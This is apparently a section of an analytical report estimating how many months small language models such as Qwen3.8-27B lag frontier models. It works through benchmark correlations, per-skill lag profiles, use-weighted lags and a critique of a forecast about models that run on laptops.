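A high score on biology questions is weak evidence that a model can help someone do laboratory work. Frontier models do appear to help a lot with written planning. In an AISI study, people without a scientific background wrote instructions for a virology procedure, and those using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan compared with those who had only the internet.

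It is less clear that models help novices carry out a plan in the laboratory. In a randomised trial that the research organisation Active Site published in 2026, novices spent several weeks on practical laboratory tasks. Those with access to frontier models from mid-2025 were not significantly more likely to complete the core tasks than those with only the internet. AISI reports from its own studies that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. But more determined participants may have both used the model more and worked harder, so this link doesn't show that using the model improved their chances.

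The trial tested frontier models that are now more than a year old, and newer ones may help more. If a small model matched their scores on written questions, that would not show that it could give a novice any practical help in a laboratory.

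## Building a lag profile for one model

A lag profile lists a small model's lag for each skill, such as mathematics, rare facts and agent work. A single figure is easier to use when choosing a model, but it is a fair summary only if a model's abilities rise and fall together. They mostly do across general-purpose models, but small distilled models can be exceptions. It is therefore safer to build the profile first and average the figures only at the end.

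### How far benchmark scores move together

Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. A rank correlation of 1 means both benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model that ranks high in coding therefore usually ranks high in mathematics too.

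Much of this agreement may only reflect progress over time. Suppose six old models all score below six new ones on two tests, but the tests' rankings are unrelated within each group. The rank correlation between the tests would still average 0.76. Epoch AI gives the same warning about benchmarks whose results run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. A high correlation across many years is therefore weak evidence that two models of the same age will rank the same way on mathematics and on facts.

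Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of test scores, called the first component, that captures the most variation between models. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captured about half the variance in the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so it works much like an overall average. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto had reported in 2024 that a few components could describe most of the differences between language models' scores.

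This evidence is less informative about small models. Epoch AI included only models with at least eight scores, and it tests small models less thoroughly than frontier ones. It also filled in missing scores using the five most similar models, which may make the benchmarks look more closely related than they are. Twelve benchmarks account for 80 per cent of the first component's weight, and none of them mainly tests recall of facts.

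Researchers also disagree about how many separate abilities the scores reflect. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another from the same year that found one. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single scale with four.

### Why small distilled models can break the pattern

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, each skill needs separate work, and scores rise together because large developers pay for all of that work.

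The second component in the same analysis is weak evidence for the contingent explanation. Models that score high on it are good at agent tasks but weaker at video and the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models and the five lowest were all OpenAI's, which suggests that a developer's priorities affect which skills improve. But the component was only borderline significant.

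If the contingent explanation is right, there is little reason to expect small models to follow the pattern, because their developers can concentrate on mathematics and code. Even if the deep explanation is right, a small model can store fewer facts than a large one.

Inkling and Inkling Small, which are both too large to be small models, show how similar overall scores can hide different strengths. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) claims "comparable performance" at a quarter of Inkling's size. Their scores of 40 and 41 on Artificial Analysis' index support this. The Decoder reports that the smaller model led on Humanity's Last Exam, by 32 per cent to 30. However, it was nine points behind on factual recall.

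### What a one-dimensional index assumes

Epoch AI's index gives each model a single capability value, so two models with the same value have the same expected score on every test, even if one is much better at mathematics and the other knows more facts.

In an invented example, an uneven model performs like a model with an index of 155 on mathematics and like one with an index of 135 on recall. Every test has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. The frontier is at 165 and gains 14 points a year.

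| Tests in the index | Fitted index | Expected score on every test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 155 | 62% | 9 |
| Three mathematics, one recall | 150.5 | 51% | 12 |
| One mathematics, one recall | 146 | 40% | 16 |
| Recall only | 135 | 18% | 26 |

With one test of each kind, the index predicts 40 per cent on both, but the model scores 62 per cent on mathematics and 18 per cent on recall, so both predictions are off by 22 points. Adding two more mathematics tests cuts the lag from 16 months to 12, although the model hasn't changed.

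### A profile of Qwen3.8-27B

Qwen3.8-27B is a better worked example than the newer Inkling 2 Mini because Qwen published its scores next to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model with a known release date. According to *20 ГБ и ноутбук* (2026), no one has independently confirmed Thinking Machines' own scores for Inkling 2 Mini, which include 46.5 per cent on the Vals Index.

Qwen3.8-27B came out in August 2026, six months after Opus 4.6, so the lag is at least six months on any test where Opus scored higher. The lag is unknown on tests where Opus scored lower or no frontier score is available.

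| Skill and test | Qwen3.8-27B | Frontier scores | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short programs (LiveCodeBench v6) | 90.3 | Opus 4.6: 88.8 | Unknown |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 73.0 | Opus 4.6: 78.2 | At least 6 |
| Building a repository (NL2Repo-Bench) | 42.3 | Opus 4.6: 47.6 | At least 6 |
| Harder software work (SWE-bench Pro) | 61.7 | Opus 4.6: 53.4, on uncorrected tasks | Not comparable |
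| Long engineering tasks (DeepSWE 1.1) | 42.2 | None | Unknown |
| Office work (CoWorkBench) | 70.7 | Opus 4.6: 68.2, on Qwen's private test | Not comparable |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 79.5 | Opus 4.6: 62.5 | Unknown |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 89.2 | Grok 4: 87; Opus 4.6: 91.3 | 6 to 12 |
| Hard academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 30.8 | Opus 4.6: 40.0 | At least 6 |
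| Business tasks, average success (ThinkingBox) | 51.7 | GPT-5.2: 46.3; GPT-5.4: 65.4 | 5 to 8 |
| Business tasks solved every time (ThinkingBox) | 38 tasks | GPT-5.2: 44 tasks | At least 8 |
| Rare facts (Li's questions) | About 47, estimated from size | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 72.6 | At least 18 |
| Composite (Artificial Analysis index) | 52 in August, 20 in November | No older models on the same version | Not comparable |

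Only two rows have an upper limit on the lag. For GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI's list ends in August 2025 with a best score of 87, so the frontier reached 89.2 between then and the release of Opus 4.6. On ThinkingBox, GPT-5.2 (December 2025) scored below Qwen3.8-27B's average, and GPT-5.4 (March 2026) scored above it. The ThinkingBox limit assumes that no frontier model had done better than GPT-5.2 by December.

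The minimum values also vary in reliability. Opus leads by over nine points on Humanity's Last Exam but by about five on the two coding tests. GPT-5.2's lead of six tasks could be luck, but GPT-5.4 solved 128 tasks every time, so five months is still a safe minimum for the lag. The rare-facts row is the least reliable because it uses the typical score for a 27-billion-parameter open-weight model instead of a measurement of Qwen3.8-27B.

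Opus 4.6 is a poor stand-in for the frontier on images, because Claude models have tended to be weaker at visual tests. On BabyVision, a test of visual reasoning, Qwen lists scores of 65.7 for its own small model and 12.6 for Opus. This large gap doesn't show that the small model has caught up with the best models.

The model card has no scores for plain factual recall, long documents or low-resource languages. Small models tend to be weak in these areas, so leaving them out of an average would make Qwen3.8-27B look closer to the frontier than it is.

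A home computer may not match the published coding scores either. Qwen ran several of the coding tests with a context window of 256,000 tokens. The model has 16 full-attention layers, each with 4 key-value heads of size 256, so at 16 bits per number a full window needs a cache of about 17 GB. The compressed model file adds 18 GB, for a total of about 35 GB, which is more than a 32 GB graphics card holds. A user with that card would have to compress the cache or accept a shorter window.

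### Weighting the lags by use

A weighted lag multiplies each skill's lag by the share of the user's work that depends on it:

weighted lag = w₁ × lag₁ + w₂ × lag₂ + … , with weights that add up to 1

The weights below describe two imaginary users, one who mostly programs and one who mostly asks factual questions without a search tool.

| Skill | Minimum lag in months | Coding user | Factual user |
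|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line work | 6 | 40% | 0% |
| Building a repository | 6 | 30% | 0% |
| Business tasks solved every time | 8 | 20% | 10% |
| Science questions | 6 | 0% | 20% |
| Rare facts | 18 | 10% | 70% |
| **Weighted minimum** | | **7.6** | **14.6** |

The same model is at least 7.6 months behind for the coding user and at least 14.6 months behind for the factual one.

Both totals are minimums, so the true difference could be smaller or larger than seven months. For the coding user's lag to reach 14.6 months, frontier models would have had to match Qwen3.8-27B on both coding tests 16 months earlier, in April 2025. That is very unlikely, because Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models at the time, scored only 19.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2's public leaderboard.

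Someone who uses the model for factual questions and adds a search tool should move most of the weight from recalling rare facts to a test of searching. Small models are close to the frontier at looking up single facts, so this user's weighted lag could fall a lot even if the model stays the same.

### Extrapolating a headline lag

*Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029* (Pateder, June 2026) forecasts that a device with 16 GB of memory will run a model as capable as Claude Fable 5 by early 2029. Anthropic released Fable 5 in the same month the forecast was published, so the forecast implies a lag of roughly two and a half years.

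Pateder measures progress with the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many benchmarks. The best score has risen steadily, and he expects that to continue. He assumes that open-weight models of any size are about four months behind, then adds a separate line for models that an average laptop could run. The forecast date is when that line reaches Fable 5's score. He doesn't account for laptops improving, which he says makes the estimate conservative.

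The forecast covers only benchmark scores. Pateder expects equal performance in real use to take another 6 to 12 months, which moves the date to between mid-2029 and early 2030. He also says it is unclear how index scores translate into ability at real tasks.

Epoch AI's shorter lag estimate of 6 to 12 months for gaming cards would put a Fable 5-level model on home hardware much sooner, between December 2026 and June 2027. Much of the difference may come from memory, since Epoch's estimate assumes a 32 GB card. According to HeadTopics, even a 3-bit version of Inkling 2 Mini needs 13 to 15 GB, which leaves a 16 GB laptop little room for anything else.

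Both calculations assume that the skills measured by the index will keep improving together. The index includes factual recall, but a model can offset poor recall with higher scores on other tests. In version 5.0.1, factual accuracy has a weight of 10 per cent, so a model 40 points behind on it loses 4 index points. It could regain them by scoring 27 points higher on a programming test with a weight of 15 per cent.

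The forecast is most likely to fail on recall. If a 16 GB laptop can spare 12 GB for the model file, it can hold about 18 billion parameters at 5.3 bits each. On Li's trend, a model of that size would answer about 44 per cent of his rare-fact questions. Even if models of a fixed size improve as fast as the upper end of his estimate, it would reach only about 54 per cent by January 2029, and GPT-5.5 has already scored 82.6 per cent. Heavier compression would make room for more parameters, but each would probably store less information.

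The index has no dedicated hacking test, so it doesn't show when laptops will match Mythos Preview at hacking, though the title's reference to Mythos could also suggest that they soon will. It also doesn't measure low-resource languages or whether an agent succeeds on every attempt. Forecasts of these skills need separate data.

A straight-line trend on an index may not continue, either. *General capability and capabilities generally* points out that the spacing of ECI scores depends on modelling assumptions, so equal score gains may not reflect equal gains in ability. Artificial Analysis has also replaced the version of its index that Pateder used. Checking his forecast in 2029 will require scores for Fable 5 and the laptop model on the same version.

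The forecast is more plausible for mathematics, science questions and short programs, where models of a fixed size have improved quickly. For those skills, a forecaster can extend the trend for models that fit in 16 GB to estimate when they will reach Fable 5's score on the same test. There is no useful trend to extend for recall of rare facts, so the forecast should leave that skill's date blank.
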